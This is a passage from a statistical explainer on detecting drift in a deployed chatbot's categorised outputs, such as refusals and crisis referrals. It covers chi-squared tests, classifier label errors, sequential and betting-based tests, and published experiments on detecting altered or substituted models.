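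To test all five categories at once, the company can find the p-value by simulation, randomly shuffling the before and after answers within each prompt. Żatuchin used a similar method to compare the four models, because all four had answered the same questions. Dividing by the design effect of 5.90 would have corrected in the wrong direction.

### Labels that are sometimes wrong

A confusion matrix shows how a classifier's labels compare with the true categories. Suppose a program labels crisis referrals with 95% sensitivity, meaning that it recognises 95% of the real ones, and a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly labels 1% of all other outputs as crisis referrals. Among 100,000 outputs from an unchanged chatbot, the average counts would be:

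| True category | Labelled as crisis referral | Labelled as something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis referral | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Anything else | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| Total | 1,470 | 98,530 | 100,000 |

Two thirds of the outputs with the label are not crisis referrals. If the chatbot stopped making referrals, the program would still apply the label to 1% of outputs. The company would see the labelled share fall from 1.47% to 1.00%, although the true referral rate had fallen from 0.5% to zero.

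For a test of crisis referrals against everything else, w² falls from 0.00503 to 0.00153. By the noncentral formula, the sample needed for 80% power rises from about 1,560 outputs to about 5,150, or 3.3 times as many. The loss is even larger for a one-sided exact test, which is certain to raise the alarm with 598 perfectly labeled outputs but needs about 3,600 for an 80% chance with this program's labels.

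Constant label errors reduce power but don't cause extra false alarms, provided the same program labelled the reference. If human reviewers labelled the reference but the program labels the monitoring sample, the company expects 5 crisis referrals in 1,000 outputs and counts about 15. The alarm then goes off in most months, even if the chatbot hasn't changed.

If the company knows the error rates, it can estimate the true proportion with a formula by Rogan and Gladen:

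true proportion = (labelled proportion − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimate both error rates from a calibration set, a smaller batch of outputs that people have also labelled. In the example, (1.47% − 1%) ÷ 94% gives the correct 0.5%. But with 1,000 outputs, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points even if the company knows the error rates exactly, so the estimate will sometimes be negative. The formula removes the bias but cannot recover the information lost through wrong labels. A company should run the alarm on the raw labels and use the corrected proportion to estimate the size of a change.

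### How accurate refusal classifiers are

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a paper on testing AI applications, lists three usual ways to identify refusals: searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using a classifier trained for the task, and asking a general language model to judge.

Phrase searches are poor at identifying refusals. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) checked three methods against human labels for 200 responses from 32 models. The phrase search missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly those in indirect language, and its precision of 93% implies about four false positives. GPT-4o as a judge was right 94% of the time. Phrase searches are also a problem in monitoring, because if an update teaches the chatbot to decline more gently, the labelled refusal rate will fall even if the chatbot refuses just as often.

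Two other studies support the result for model judges. *Blind Refusal* (2026) compared a judge with two reviewers on whether 200 responses helped, deflected or refused outright. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.89 with one reviewer and 0.93 with the other. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) found a kappa above 0.89 for each of two judges on 1,540 responses.

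*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to the running example. Its judge, GPT-5.5, correctly classified 95 of 100 responses as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance. It also sorted 77 refusals by the reason given (a lack of ability, a policy, an ethical objection or no reason) and got 72 right. Accuracy was lower for some finer features, such as 81% for whether the response recommended a morally better alternative.

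*Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of code hallucinations, also found that its judge was less accurate with finer categories. The judge found every refusal that people had labelled and agreed with them on 94% of outcomes, but on only 67% of hallucination types. Splitting categories can therefore add label errors as well as lower the expected counts.

Some disagreements about labels have no right answer. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of human annotators agreed on only 90% to 95% of responses. The doubtful cases were responses that partially complied, so the chatbot's labels would probably be least reliable at the border between a partial answer and a refusal.

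An accuracy of about 95% may be good enough for common categories, but for a category at 0.5% the false-positive rate matters most, and the validation samples are too small to measure it. By the rule of three, a judge that makes no false positives on 100 responses could still have a rate of 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 300 responses without a false positive, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 3,000. Li and colleagues also used only harmful prompts, whereas most of the chatbot's users make ordinary requests.

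Asking the same judge about each output several times adds less information than it seems to, because a judge that misjudges a response once will often do so again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) treats repeated judgements as correlated and applies the same design effect as for conversations.

The classifier's error rates may also change when the model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity minus false-positive rate, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking answers from the model Qwen 2.5 but 0.09 when marking those from Gemma 3. Marking hard exam answers is more difficult than recognising refusals, so refusal judges may well be more stable. Still, Fiedler found that using the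 same error rates to correct two models' scores could make the better model look worse. A company that updates its chatbot should therefore have people label a new calibration set.

### Telling a changed model from changed prompts or labels

The labelled proportions depend on what users ask, how the model answers and how the classifier labels the answers. To find out which of these has changed, the company has to hold the others fixed.

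| Check | What the company holds fixed | What a change points to |
|---|---|---|
| Label stored outputs again | The outputs | The classifier |
| Ask the fixed prompts again | The prompts and the classifier | The model or its settings |
| Count the types of user prompt | The rules for sorting prompts | What users ask |
| Compare outputs within each type of prompt | The mix of prompt types | The model, the classifier or changes within a type |

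The easiest check is to run the classifier again on stored outputs. Any change in the labels beyond the classifier's own randomness must come from a change in the classifier. This check is especially useful when the classifier is another company's model, which may change without notice. But it cannot show whether an unchanged classifier makes more mistakes on an updated chatbot's new style of answer. People have to label some of the new outputs to find that out.

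Fixed prompts show whether the system behaves differently, but the cause may not be the model. In Żatuchin's study, the first 600 calls to OpenAI's model went through an interface that did not support web search for that model, and no error message revealed the problem. Żatuchin had to collect all 600 answers again. In monitoring, a similar mistake would look like a changed model. Fixed prompts also can't show how the chatbot handles new kinds of request, so they can't replace a sample of real conversations.

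For real conversations, the company can sort the prompts into types, or strata. Suppose that before release, 95% of prompts were ordinary and 5% were sensitive. The chatbot cited a policy to refuse 1% of the ordinary prompts and 31% of the sensitive ones, or 2.5% of all prompts. Then a news story raises the share of sensitive prompts to 12%, and policy refusals rise to 4.6%, or 46 in 1,000 outputs. The ordinary test will usually raise the alarm, although the chatbot treats each type of prompt exactly as before.

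A stratified test calculates X² separately for each type, using that type's reference proportions and its number of prompts in the monitoring sample. Adding the two values gives a statistic with eight degrees of freedom and a critical value of 15.507. The news story does not affect this statistic, because the chatbot still refuses 1% of ordinary prompts and 31% of sensitive ones. A separate test on the prompts compares the 120 sensitive prompts with the expected 50 and gives an X² of 103, so the company can see that users' requests have changed.

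Stratification makes sparse categories even sparser. Dividing 120 sensitive prompts among five output categories leaves some very small expected counts. If the company expects a shift in the same direction in every stratum, it can use the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which combines the strata into one comparison of a single category with the rest. Żatuchin used this test with each question as its own stratum, and the results agreed with those from the shuffling method.

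The strata also have to capture the prompt features that affect refusals. If sensitive prompts become more extreme while their share stays at 5%, an unchanged chatbot will refuse more of them, and the stratified test will wrongly indicate a change in the model. A change in the model can also change the prompts. When a model becomes stricter, users may rephrase refused requests and try again, which increases the share of sensitive prompts as well as the rate at which the model refuses them. Fixed prompts avoid both problems because users' behaviour doesn't affect them.

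## What repeated checks do to false alarms and delay

An unchanged chatbot has a 95% chance of passing one test at the 5% level. If the company tests a fresh sample every week, the chance of passing all 52 tests in a year is 0.95⁵², or 7%. The chance of at least one false alarm is therefore 93%, and the average number is 2.6 a year. Monthly tests lower the chance of a false alarm within the year to 46%. Farran (2026) warns in *When Your Model Stops Working* that daily tests make one almost certain.

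These figures assume an exactly known reference, since any error in it would carry over from week to week.

The company can limit the risk of a false alarm over the whole year to 5% by testing each week at a level of 0.05 ÷ 52, or about 0.1%. This raises the critical value from 9.488 to about 18.6. The company then needs about 900 outputs a week, up from 465, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of policy refusals, according to the noncentral formula.

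### Rechecking a growing sample

Suppose the company instead adds each week's outputs to one growing sample and recalculates X² on the whole sample. Successive values of X² are similar because they share most of their data, so false alarms accumulate more slowly than with fresh samples. For a test of one category against the rest, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five equally spaced checks, 19% after ten and 32% after fifty.

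The probability of a false alarm keeps rising as checks on a growing sample continue, and with unlimited checks a false alarm is certain. Once the sample has grown a hundredfold, the original outputs make up only 1% of it, so X² is practically a new draw against the same threshold. In *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, Lindon and Malek (2020) compared two tests in a simulation without drift. Stopping as soon as the chi-squared p-value fell below 0.05 produced 654 false rejections, while a test designed for continuous checking produced 37.

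If the company knows how many checks it will make, it can use a group sequential test, which divides the 5% false-alarm allowance among them. Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* describes how Spotify uses this method for its experiments. The method would suit four planned checks in the month after an update, but not open-ended monitoring, because the allowance is used up by the last planned check.

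### Several features at once

The company may also run a separate test for each of twenty languages. If the tests are independent and nothing has changed, at least one will raise an alarm in 64% of weeks.

The Bonferroni correction tests each language at 0.05 ÷ 20, or 0.25%. It controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false alarm among the twenty tests, under any dependence between them. Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg's 1995 procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all the alarms raised. The company sorts its p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th with i × 0.05 ÷ 20. It finds the last p-value that is no larger than its limit and raises an alarm for that language and every language before it. This procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some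 kinds of positive dependence.

Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, and all the others are above 0.05. Bonferroni flags only the first language. Benjamini–Hochberg flags all four, because its limits for them are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01. Benjamini–Hochberg is better if the company can tolerate investigating an occasional false lead, and Bonferroni is better if every alarm triggers an expensive response, such as withdrawing an update.

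Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests every week. When no language has changed, every alarm is false, so both procedures still raise a false alarm in about 5% of weeks, and the probability of at least one in a year is again about 93%. Applying Bonferroni to all 1,040 tests in the year would require a level of about 0.005% for each, which is strict enough that the company should find the threshold by simulation.

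Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, reports that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms in simulated daily monitoring of 14 features, but the paper's tables give identical false-alarm counts with and without the correction.

### How long the window should be

Suppose the company labels 50 outputs a day. It could test each day's outputs separately or test all 1,500 together at the end of the month. In this table, the daily figures for false alarms and detection are exact, while the monthly ones are large-sample approximations.

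| | Daily window, 50 outputs | Monthly window, 1,500 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse categories | Four of five | None |
| Smallest expected count | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| False-alarm rate per test | 6.9% | About 5% |
| False alarms per year | About 25 | 0.6 |
| Chance that one full window detects a doubling of policy refusals | 19% | Over 99% |
| Average delay before an alarm after the doubling | About 5 days | About 4 weeks |

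The daily test has a short delay mainly because it goes off so often. An unchanged chatbot sets it off about every two weeks, so an alarm five days after a real change is hard to distinguish from a false alarm. If the company raised the daily threshold until false alarms were as rare as with the monthly test, the daily test would have less than a 1% chance of detecting the doubling each day, and the average delay would exceed three months.

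Daily windows are useless for detecting that crisis referrals have stopped, because the alarm would go off less often after the change than before it, on fewer than 4% of days. A monthly window would detect the loss about 58% of the time.

But a long window mixes outputs from before and after a change. If policy refusals double on day 21 of a 30-day month, only a third of the window reflects the new rate, so the shift in the month's average proportions is a third of its full size and the noncentrality λ is a ninth of what it would be if the whole month had changed. The month's test has a power of about 34%, whereas a test on only the last 500 outputs would have about 83%. However, the company doesn't know when to start the shorter window, and trying many starting days is another form of repeated testing.

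The best window length depends on the size of the change. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) point out in *E-detectors* that this size is usually unknown. A sudden jump to 50% refusals would show up in a single day, while a slow change might take several months of outputs to detect. A company could run a short and a long window together and split the false-alarm rate between them.

The choice of window matters even more for rules that ignore the sample size. Singh tested the population stability index with the usual industry threshold of 0.2. With no drift, it raised alarms on all 30 days at 50 records a day, on about 12 of them at 150 and on fewer than one at 250. The index multiplied by the number of records behaves roughly like X², so the same threshold corresponds to an X² of 10 at 50 records and 50 at 250.

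### Control charts and cumulative sums

Factories have long used control charts for repeated checks. A control chart plots a statistic for each sample and signals when the statistic crosses a limit. *GLR Charts for Monitoring Multiple Proportions* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2012) traces charts based on the chi-squared distribution to work by Duncan in 1950. Such a chart is a series of Pearson's tests, each using only the current sample.

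Engineers usually describe a chart's false alarms by its average run length, the average number of samples until a false alarm. If the tests are independent, this is one divided by the false-alarm rate, or 20 at the 5% level. A common choice in industry is 370, which for the chatbot means a critical value of about 16.3 and, with weekly samples, a false alarm about once every seven years. The chance of a false alarm in any given year is still 13%, because an average run length does not limit the probability of an early one.

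A chart can also track a weighted average of X² values that gives older values less weight, which makes small, lasting shifts easier to see. The simulations in *A New EWMA Control Chart for Monitoring Multinomial Proportions* used four categories and a target average run length of 370. With large-sample limits and no more than 20 items per sample, the actual average ranged from 417 to 3,881 for equal proportions and from 149 to 334 for unequal ones. Both errors are in the direction Haldane's variance formula suggests. Limits found by simulation brought the average close to 370 in every case.

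The cumulative-sum method, or CUSUM, does without windows. The company specifies the reference proportions and the changed proportions that it wants to detect, then updates a score S after every output:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + ln(changed proportion ÷ reference proportion))

The proportions are those of the output's category. If S is set up to detect a doubling of policy refusals with a matching drop in full answers, each policy refusal adds ln(0.05 ÷ 0.025) = 0.693, and each full answer subtracts ln(0.9 ÷ 0.875) = 0.028. Other outputs leave S unchanged. S tends to fall before the change, and the limit at zero keeps it from falling so far that a later alarm would be delayed. After the doubling, S rises by an average of about 0.010 per output.

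A threshold of S = 5.3 gives a false alarm about once every 30,000 outputs, the same rate as the monthly test at the 5% level. The average delay after a doubling is about 450 outputs, or nine days, compared with about four weeks for the monthly test.

The method is this fast because it is designed to detect one particular change. If crisis referrals turned into full answers, S would fall slightly faster than before and the alarm would become even rarer. Lee and colleagues simulated the problem with items graded good, fair or bad in proportions of 65%, 25% and 10%. Their CUSUM chart gave a false alarm after 280 items on average. It detected the shift it was designed for, to about 45%, 30% and 25%, after 22 items. When the proportions moved the other way, to 70%, 23% and 7%, it took 1,081 items to raise an alarm.

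Lee and colleagues' chart estimates the changed proportions from the data and searches over possible times of change. It took 33 items to detect the planned shift and 203 to detect the opposite one. They also tried proportions of 99.4%, 0.5% and 0.1%. They report that, apart from the smallest shift, their chart did better overall than CUSUM even in the planned direction. A company that wants to catch unexpected changes should probably accept the extra delay in detecting planned ones.

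These calculations also assume that multinomial sampling is the only source of variation. *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), a guide to software for public health surveillance, warns that real proportions usually vary more over time, so false alarms may be more frequent than calculated.

### Tests that allow a check after every output

An anytime-valid test limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company checks. Such tests use e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number, calculated from data, that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Richter, He and colleagues (2025) explain e-values through betting in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*. A gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the null hypothesis. Each e-value multiplies the gambler's wealth. If each e-value averages exactly 1 under the null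 hypothesis, given everything that came before, the running product is called a test martingale.

If the null hypothesis is true, the gambler's game is either fair or unfavorable. A 1939 result of Jean Ville's implies that the gambler's wealth then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The company can therefore update the wealth after every output and raise an alarm if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the chatbot's whole life.

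Lindon and Malek give a test martingale for multinomial counts. The company chooses a positive pseudo-count for each category, which acts like outputs seen in advance. After every output it updates the wealth:

new wealth = old wealth × predicted proportion ÷ reference proportion

predicted proportion = (pseudo-count + earlier outputs in the category) ÷ (all pseudo-counts + all earlier outputs)

The factor is the predicted proportion of the output's category divided by that category's reference proportion. If nothing has changed, each category occurs with its reference proportion, so averaging the factor multiplies each ratio by its own denominator. The average is then the sum of the predicted proportions, which is 1. This holds for any sample size and any proportions, so the test needs no minimum expected count.

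The pseudo-counts affect only the test's power, but the effect is large. Lindon and Malek suggest making them proportional to the reference if the company expects small changes. With pseudo-counts of 270, 18, 7.5, 3 and 1.5 (300 in total), the running example's month of 1,000 outputs would end with a wealth of about 1.2, whereas Pearson's test raised an alarm on the same counts. With a pseudo-count of 1 for every category, the wealth would be about 0.00004, because the gambler loses heavily while learning that most outputs are full answers.

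With the pseudo-counts that total 300, the test needs roughly 600 outputs for an even chance of detecting a doubling of policy refusals that starts at release. A single planned Pearson's test needs 250, but the company would have to guess the size of the change in advance. If half of all outputs suddenly became policy refusals, the wealth would pass 20 after about 18 outputs, which is less than half a day's labels.

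The test is much slower if the change comes late. After a year without drift, the chatbot has produced 18,250 labelled outputs, and new ones hardly change the predictions. A doubling would then take more than 4,000 outputs, or about 80 days, to detect. Farran's remedy, developed for monitoring forecasts, is to start a new betting process at every step and divide the initial stake among these processes. The process that starts at step t gets a share of 1 ÷ (t(t + 1)), so that the shares add up to 1. If the chatbot's company started one each day, the process from day 365 would have to multiply its stake by about 2.7 million to set off the alarm on its own. The delay would still fall to five or six weeks.

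Shin and colleagues avoid the shrinking stakes by giving a weaker guarantee. They start each process with a full stake of 1 and add up the wealth of all the processes. If one process starts each day and the alarm goes off when the total reaches 600, the average time to a false alarm is at least 600 days. The total will eventually reach 600 by chance, so the probability of ever having a false alarm is no longer limited to 5%. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) notes that the stricter limit often means a longer delay.

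The table gives approximate delays for the chatbot at 50 outputs a day.

| Method | Limit on false alarms | Delay after policy refusals double |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly Pearson's test, 5% level | One in 20 months on average | About 4 weeks |
| CUSUM planned for this change | One in 20 months on average | 9 days |
| Sum of daily betting processes | At most one in 600 days on average | 2 to 3 weeks |
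| One betting process from release | 5% chance of ever having one | 12 days at release, 80 days after a year |

The company can run one betting process per language and average the wealth across them. This works because an average of e-values is also an e-value (*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, 2021). With twenty languages, the average reaches 20 when their total wealth reaches 400, whether that comes from one language or several.

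Rare categories can still make the wealth jump. If a type of failure has a reference proportion of 1 in 10,000, its share of the 300 pseudo-counts is 0.03. The first such failure leaves the wealth the same or lowers it, but a second soon afterwards can multiply it by up to 34. The 5% limit on false alarms still holds. Evidence that a category has disappeared builds slowly, as with every other test. If crisis referrals turned into full answers, even a gambler who knew the new proportions would gain only about 0.5% per output and need about 600 outputs to reach a wealth of 20.

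The guarantee depends on independent outputs. If several come from one conversation, the bets are no longer fair, and the wealth can grow without any drift. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues for monitoring how outputs depend on what came before them, because users and tools respond to earlier answers. For the chatbot, labeling one output per conversation is simpler.

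## Experiments that change a model or its inputs on purpose

When an alarm goes off in real use, the company rarely knows whether the true proportions of the model's outputs have changed. Researchers get around this by causing the drift themselves. They alter a model or its inputs and count how often a test detects the change. To measure false alarms, they must run the same test with the model and its inputs unchanged.

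No published experiment appears to change a model or its inputs on purpose and then apply Pearson's chi-squared test to the model's types of refusal. The closest experiment applies the test to language models' multiple-choice answers. Others use it on image classifiers, or use different tests on text, toxicity scores and refusal rates.

### Activations inside image classifiers

In *Detecting Concept Drift in Neural Networks Using Chi-squared Goodness of Fit Testing* (2025), Ayers, Ramanan and Khan trained three neural networks on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. They applied the chi-squared test to the networks' activations, the numbers that nodes inside a network pass on, rather than to their answers. The reference activations came from 10,000 images that they had held back from training, and the monitoring activations came from MNIST's 10,000 test images.

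They tested each node in three steps:

1. Divide both sets of 10,000 activations at random into subsets of 500, which gives 20 pairs of subsets.
2. For each pair, divide the range from the smallest to the largest activation into 30 equal bins and count the activations in each bin.
3. Calculate X² with the reference subset's counts as the expected counts. The node passes if X² is no higher than 49.588, the critical value for 29 degrees of freedom at the 1% level.

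A node's pass rate is the share of its 20 tests that it passes. The global pass rate is the share of nodes whose pass rate is above 50%. A global pass rate of 60% means that 60% of the nodes passed at least 11 of their 20 tests, not that 60% of all tests passed.

For the main experiment, Ayers and colleagues inverted the test images, so that dark pixels became light and light ones dark.

| Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, inverted | Global pass rate, unaltered | Global pass rate, inverted |
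|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 90.7% | 5.4% | 60.3% | 0.2% |
| Convolutional network | 92.8% | 10.7% | 73.8% | 0.5% |
| Vision transformer | 89.0% | 9.7% | 76.8% | 0.4% |

They also added random noise of increasing strength, and the pass rates fell along with the accuracy.

Inverting every image is such a drastic change that almost any test should detect it. The results on unaltered images are more informative. There, between 23% and 40% of the nodes failed at least half of their tests, even though each test had a nominal level of 1%.

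One likely cause is that the formula treated the reference counts as exact, although each reference subset had only 500 activations. With two samples of equal size, this roughly doubles X², as explained earlier, so an unchanged node would exceed the critical value in about 69% of tests. Ayers and colleagues do not give this figure.

The 69% also assumes that all 30 bins are well filled, which cannot be true of most nodes. If it were, only about 2% of the nodes would have passed most of their tests. Two of the networks turn negative activations into zeros, so for many of their nodes, most activations probably fall into one bin, leaving others almost empty. A node that always outputs zero would pass every test. Ayers and colleagues do not explain how they handled bins with a reference count of zero.

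The unaltered test images are also an imperfect control. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) found that MNIST's training and test images differ, most visibly in how people wrote the digit 6. Some of the failures on unaltered images may therefore be correct detections of a small difference. Comparing two random halves of the held-back images would have been a cleaner control.

A team could still use the method by watching for the pass rate to fall below its usual level. The team would first have to measure how much the pass rate varies without drift, which the study did not do. It would also need access to the network's activations, which outside users of a commercial model do not have.

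### Predicted classes

Rabanser and colleagues had already tried Pearson's test on counts of how often classifiers predicted each class. They trained the classifiers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used the two-sample version of the test at the 5% level, with 10 to 10,000 monitoring images.

The shifts included noise, rotated images, images altered to fool the classifier and the removal of some images of one class. Most of them affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images concerned. For comparison, Rabanser and colleagues tested the probabilities the classifier gave to each class. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, with a Bonferroni correction for the ten classes. The table gives the share of shifts each method detected.

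| Monitoring images | Pearson's test on predicted classes | Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on class probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 19% |
| 100 | 22% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 57% | 79% |

Predicted classes contain less information than probabilities. Noise can lower the probability a classifier assigns to an image being a seven without changing the predicted class, and Pearson's test on the classes cannot detect that. Labels such as "full answer" have the same weakness, since a chatbot's answers can get much worse without changing category.

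These detection rates are averages over strong and faint shifts, so they don't give the power against any particular shift. Removing images from one class is the shift most like output drift. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate classifier and a reference of 10,000 images, the noncentral formula gives 80% power with about 140 monitoring images if the whole class disappears, and with about 670 if half of it does. If only a tenth disappears, the reference is too small for any monitoring sample to reach 80% power.

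Rabanser and colleagues included a case with no shift to check for false alarms. But they averaged over only five random splits of the data, which is too few to tell a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 15%.

### Multiple-choice answers from language models

Many people use language models through relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. A dishonest relay can save money by substituting a cheaper model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Pearson's two-sample test to detect such substitutions.

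Language models choose some options more often than others even when no option is correct, and the options they favour differ between models. Sixteen models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, were asked five questions, each with a fixed set of options such as letters, numbers or colours. A program sorted the answers into categories, with an extra category for answers that matched none of the options.

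For each question, Miao and colleagues collected 1,000 reference answers from the genuine model and compared them with 50 answers from the model under test. They then combined the five p-values into one statistic:

T = the average, over the five questions, of tan(π × (0.5 − p))

A p-value near 0.5 adds almost nothing to T, and a very small one adds a great deal. If four of the p-values are near 0.5, the fifth has to be about 0.01 or lower to set off the alarm at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for five tests has the same 0.01 threshold.

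Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of the models with another, 1,000 times each. For most replacements, the average combined p-value was between 0.0001 and 0.001. The hardest replacement to detect was Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, with an average of about 0.005.

Miao and colleagues also tested each model against its own reference. The average p-value was between 0.5 and 0.63, close to the 0.5 that a well-calibrated test should give, but an average does not show how often p falls below 0.05. For four of the models, they report that more than 99.5% of decisions were correct with 50 answers per question. This figure is an average over 16 cases for each model, only one of which is the genuine model, so the false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%.

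With only 10 answers per question, the test still decided correctly 97.8% of the time for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. Many categories must have been sparse at that size. Even with 50 answers, any option that makes up less than 10% of a model's answers has an expected count below 5, and a single answer that never appeared in the reference adds 20 to X². The test worked anyway because the models' most common answers differ so much.

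Replacing the whole model is a much larger change than most output drift. Miao and colleagues also simulated relays that substitute another model for only some requests. For these relays, they estimated the share of substituted requests but did not report how often the test would raise an alarm. When half of the requests went to another model, the estimate was typically off by 6 percentage points with 50 answers per question and 3 points with 200.

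Another experiment kept the same model but changed its settings in 26 ways. The smallest changes included adding a neutral system prompt, an instruction placed before the user's message. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, none of the small changes set off the alarm more than 31% of the time. For the other three models, some small changes set it off often. Larger changes, such as telling the model to prefer the last option, set it off every time for GPT-6 Sol. But some of the large changes never set it off for Claude Sonnet 5.5 or DeepSeek Flash.

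An alarm after release could therefore come from a harmless edit to the chatbot's system prompt. The company should keep a record of such edits, and perhaps measure a new reference after each one.

### Whole answers as categories

Sorting outputs into a few categories throws away most of the text. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared tests that use the text itself. They asked open Llama and Mistral models to continue Wikipedia passages, using 25 prompts and limiting each answer to 50 tokens (words or parts of words).

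They then altered the models. Some versions stored the model's numbers at lower precision, which is called quantization and saves money. Others had a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. One of the tests was a relative of Pearson's that treats every distinct answer to a prompt as its own category. Apart from a constant, its statistic is

the sum, over all distinct answers, of ((a − b)² − a − b) ÷ (a + b)

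where a and b are the numbers of times the answer appears in the two samples. With long answers, nearly every one is unique, so a is 1 and b is 0 or the reverse. Each term is then (1 − 1) ÷ 1 = 0, and the statistic is zero whether or not the model has changed.

Gao and colleagues got better results from a test that counts the positions where two answers have the same token. With an average of 10 answers per prompt, or 250 in each sample, its median power was 77.4%. When they increased the length of the answers from 1 token to 50 at this sample size, the chi-squared statistic lost power much faster than this test did. They set all the thresholds by simulating samples from the unaltered model, so sparse categories didn't cause extra false alarms.

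The better test also detected fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. It had more than 50% power after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia passages. But it was much weaker at detecting the mildest form of quantization.

A test on whole answers may raise an alarm over changes in wording that no user would mind. A test on five broad categories is unaffected by such changes, which is useful if the company only wants to know whether the chatbot refuses more often.

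Gao and colleagues also tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in 2024, and 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three unofficial resellers. The prompts included two standard sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, but the test compared the text of the answers, not the types of refusal. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify that a reseller is honest.

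*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes another way to detect quantized or fine-tuned substitutes. The method requires a local copy of the genuine model, so it suits an auditor of open models better than a customer of a closed one.

### Prompts that make small changes visible

The choice of prompts can matter more than the choice of test. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look only at the first token of each answer, so their outputs are categorical. They set the model's temperature, which controls how random its choices are, as low as possible. For most prompts, the model then gives the same first token every time. For a few, the two most likely tokens have almost the same probability, and the first token varies.

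A tiny change in the model can break a tie between its most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues prove that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change vanishes for prompts with a single most likely token, while for prompts with a tie it grows without limit for nearly all changes. To find suitable prompts, they send each random input three times and keep those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial models they tried.

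The test checks whether the set of possible tokens has changed, and it controls the false-alarm rate at any sample size. On a benchmark of deliberately altered models, it cost one thirtieth as much as the next cheapest method that uses only the model's text. It was also tried on 131 commercial endpoints.

A similar argument applies to Pearson's test at ordinary temperatures. Suppose the chatbot refuses a prompt with probability p, and an update raises the log-odds of refusal, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), by a small amount d. The probability then rises by about p(1 − p) × d. For a test of refusals against everything else,

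w² = (p(1 − p) × d)² ÷ (p(1 − p)) = p(1 − p) × d²

This is largest when p is one half. A prompt that the chatbot refuses half the time gives a w² about ten times as large as one it refuses 2.5% of the time, so the company needs only about a tenth as many outputs.

A company could keep a set of borderline prompts and repeat them after every update. An alarm would show that the chatbot has changed, but not how much the change matters to users, who may rarely send prompts like these.

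### Toxicity and translation scores

The betting test by Richter and colleagues allows a check after every output, and they tried it on models that they had altered themselves. The test gives the same prompts to the original and the current model. A program scores each answer between 0 and 1, for example for toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier prompts to tell the two models' scores apart and bets on the next pair. Each pair multiplies the gambler's wealth by

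(1 + network's output for the original score − network's output for the current score) ÷ e^ε

The tolerance ε reduces the return on every bet. If ε is zero, any difference between the models will eventually make the wealth grow large. With a larger ε, wealth grows in the long run only if the network can separate the scores by more than ε. As in the other betting tests, the alarm goes off when the wealth reaches 20.

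In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues removed the safety training of three open models by fine-tuning them on harmful answers. They saved ten versions of each model during the process and set the test's tolerance to zero. For Llama 3, the test detected even the version closest to the original in almost 80% of runs of up to 2,000 prompts. It needed fewer prompts to detect versions that had changed more.

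They also compared each unchanged model with itself in 24 runs of up to 4,000 prompts. The betting test gave one false alarm for Llama 3 and none for the other two models. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test repeated on the growing sample gave two false alarms for each of two models and none for the third. These counts are too small to settle much, since a test with a true false-alarm rate of 10% would produce at most one false alarm in 24 runs about 29% of the time. The mathematical guarantee is a better reason to trust the betting test.

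In one experiment with a tolerance, Richter and colleagues set the acceptable change, ε, to the distance Llama 3's toxicity scores moved when they changed only its sampling settings. They then fine-tuned the model on ordinary tasks such as classifying text or writing code. All five resulting models were more toxic than the original, and the test detected each of them in every run of 4,000 prompts. One was more toxic than a model deliberately trained to refuse less.

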